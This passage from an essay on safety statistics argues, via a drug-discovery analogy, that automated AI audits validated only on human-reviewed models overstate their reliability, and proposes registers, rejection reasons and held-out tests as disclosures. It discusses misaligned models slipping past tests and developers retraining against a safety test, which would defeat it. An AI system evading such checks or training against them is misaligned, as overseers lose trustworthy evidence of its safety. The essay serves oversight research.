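Suppose, for illustration, that the computer model misjudges 2% of ordinary compounds and 40% of compounds in the suspect class. The same model's error rate is then 2.4% among fully tested compounds, 5.0% among everything chemists proposed, and 7.7% among the generator's proposals. The 2.4% figure was accurate while chemists were removing most of the suspect class, but it became misleading when the company stopped relying on them to do so.

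Dunn and Beltran emphasize that if nobody ever measured the outcome for an excluded kind of compound, statistical reweighting can't fill the gap, and someone has to test some of those compounds. They also distinguish between two effects of the chemists' caution, which kept data about suspect compounds out of the records and may have protected patients. A replacement safeguard can restore the protection without supplying the missing data, and collecting that data doesn't by itself restore the protection. Their proposed procedure for checking both is still untested, but they describe how researchers could evaluate it.

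An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping a slow human review because its automated audit has an excellent record. If that record comes from versions that had already passed the human review, it is weak evidence of how well the audit will work alone. The developer could test this by running the audit on versions that the reviewers rejected.

However, developers discard some models because they are slow or bad at coding, not because they are misaligned, just as chemists abandoned some compounds because they were hard to make or unlikely to sell. Counting every rejected model as misaligned would make the training process look worse than it is, so the records have to include the reason for each rejection.

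### What developers could disclose

Each fact that a corrected estimate needs corresponds to something a developer could record and publish, or show to an auditor.

| What the estimate needs | What the developer could disclose |
|---|---|
| A definition of success | The intended behaviour and the conditions it covers, written down before training |
| Every attempt | A dated register of training runs, with an entry before each run starts |
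| The filter's rule | Release criteria, all exceptions, and the number of versions rejected for each reason |
| The test's error rates | Results on planted flaws and on harmless models, for each generation |
| Dependence between attempts | Which runs share a pretrained model, training data or method |
| Whether the filter will stay the same | Notice when a test changes, is dropped or becomes part of training |

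A register matters because people tend to forget or reinterpret failures once they know the result. Theodoro's study is a small example of how one helps. He registered 300 runs for the main condition in advance, then excluded 23 because of technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop went to sleep or was low on battery. The interval contained the true number in 97% of the remaining runs. If the 23 count as failures, the figure drops to 90%, and the study can no longer show that the method met its target. Readers can judge which figure is fairer only because they know about the excluded runs.

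At least one test should also play no part in training or in choosing between versions. An outside body could hold it, since developers might otherwise be tempted to retrain after seeing the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends related rules for safety tests in general, including fixing the number of attempts in advance and tying each result to a specific model version. It notes that organizations' procedures currently differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

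### Costs and objections

Developers will object that a register would reveal trade secrets. The number and timing of a company's training runs could help competitors estimate its computing power and guess when its next model will appear, and the reasons for failures could help them avoid the same mistakes. Dunn and Beltran faced this objection in the drug industry, where companies guard their records of abandoned compounds. They propose that an authorized auditor examine the full records in confidence, while the public sees only totals. This would work for AI too, although the public would have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would need enough access to notice an unregistered run.

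An attempt is also hard to define. If a developer pretrains one model, starts its later training six times from the same point, saves 50 snapshots along the way and releases one, its success rate could be 1 in 1, 1 in 6 or 1 in 50. The last is clearly wrong, because it counts unfinished snapshots as failures. A workable rule might count an attempt each time the developer starts or restarts the later training with the intention of releasing the result if it passes, which would exclude small experiments. The developer would have to declare its intention before the run, since it could otherwise relabel every failure as an experiment.

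Any such rule is partly arbitrary, but an estimate can still be useful if the rule stays the same from year to year. A rise from 2 restarts per released model to 12 would be a warning sign under almost any definition, though it could also mean the developer had become stricter.

Publishing the number of rejected models could also make developers look worse for testing thoroughly, just as incident counts can make them look worse for searching thoroughly. Reporting the tests' sensitivity beside the count would help, although most newspaper readers would probably still notice only the count. Models that pass a sensitive test with a high rejection rate can be safer than models that pass an insensitive test with a low rejection rate.

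A corrected estimate also requires more computing power. To learn the error rates properly, developers would have to build and test many deliberately flawed models, and investigate some rejected versions that they would rather delete. Developers who keep a test out of training also give up a chance to fix whatever it finds, at least until another test can replace it.

Full disclosure would still leave large uncertainty, because each developer makes few full-scale attempts. Even if we knew that 3 of 5 independent attempts had produced an aligned model, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 15% to 95%. Pooling several developers' results would narrow the interval, but only if their training methods were similar enough to have roughly the same success rate.

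Developers already report some of the items on this list. Anthropic's documents on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describe the filters and give some of the tests' error rates, but not the number of versions or retraining rounds.

AI laws mostly concern models that developers release. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while they operate, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and evaluated them. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law explicitly requires developers to report how many versions they rejected. Regulators could add this to the existing paperwork fairly easily, but the numbers would be hard to interpret until developers agreed on what to count.
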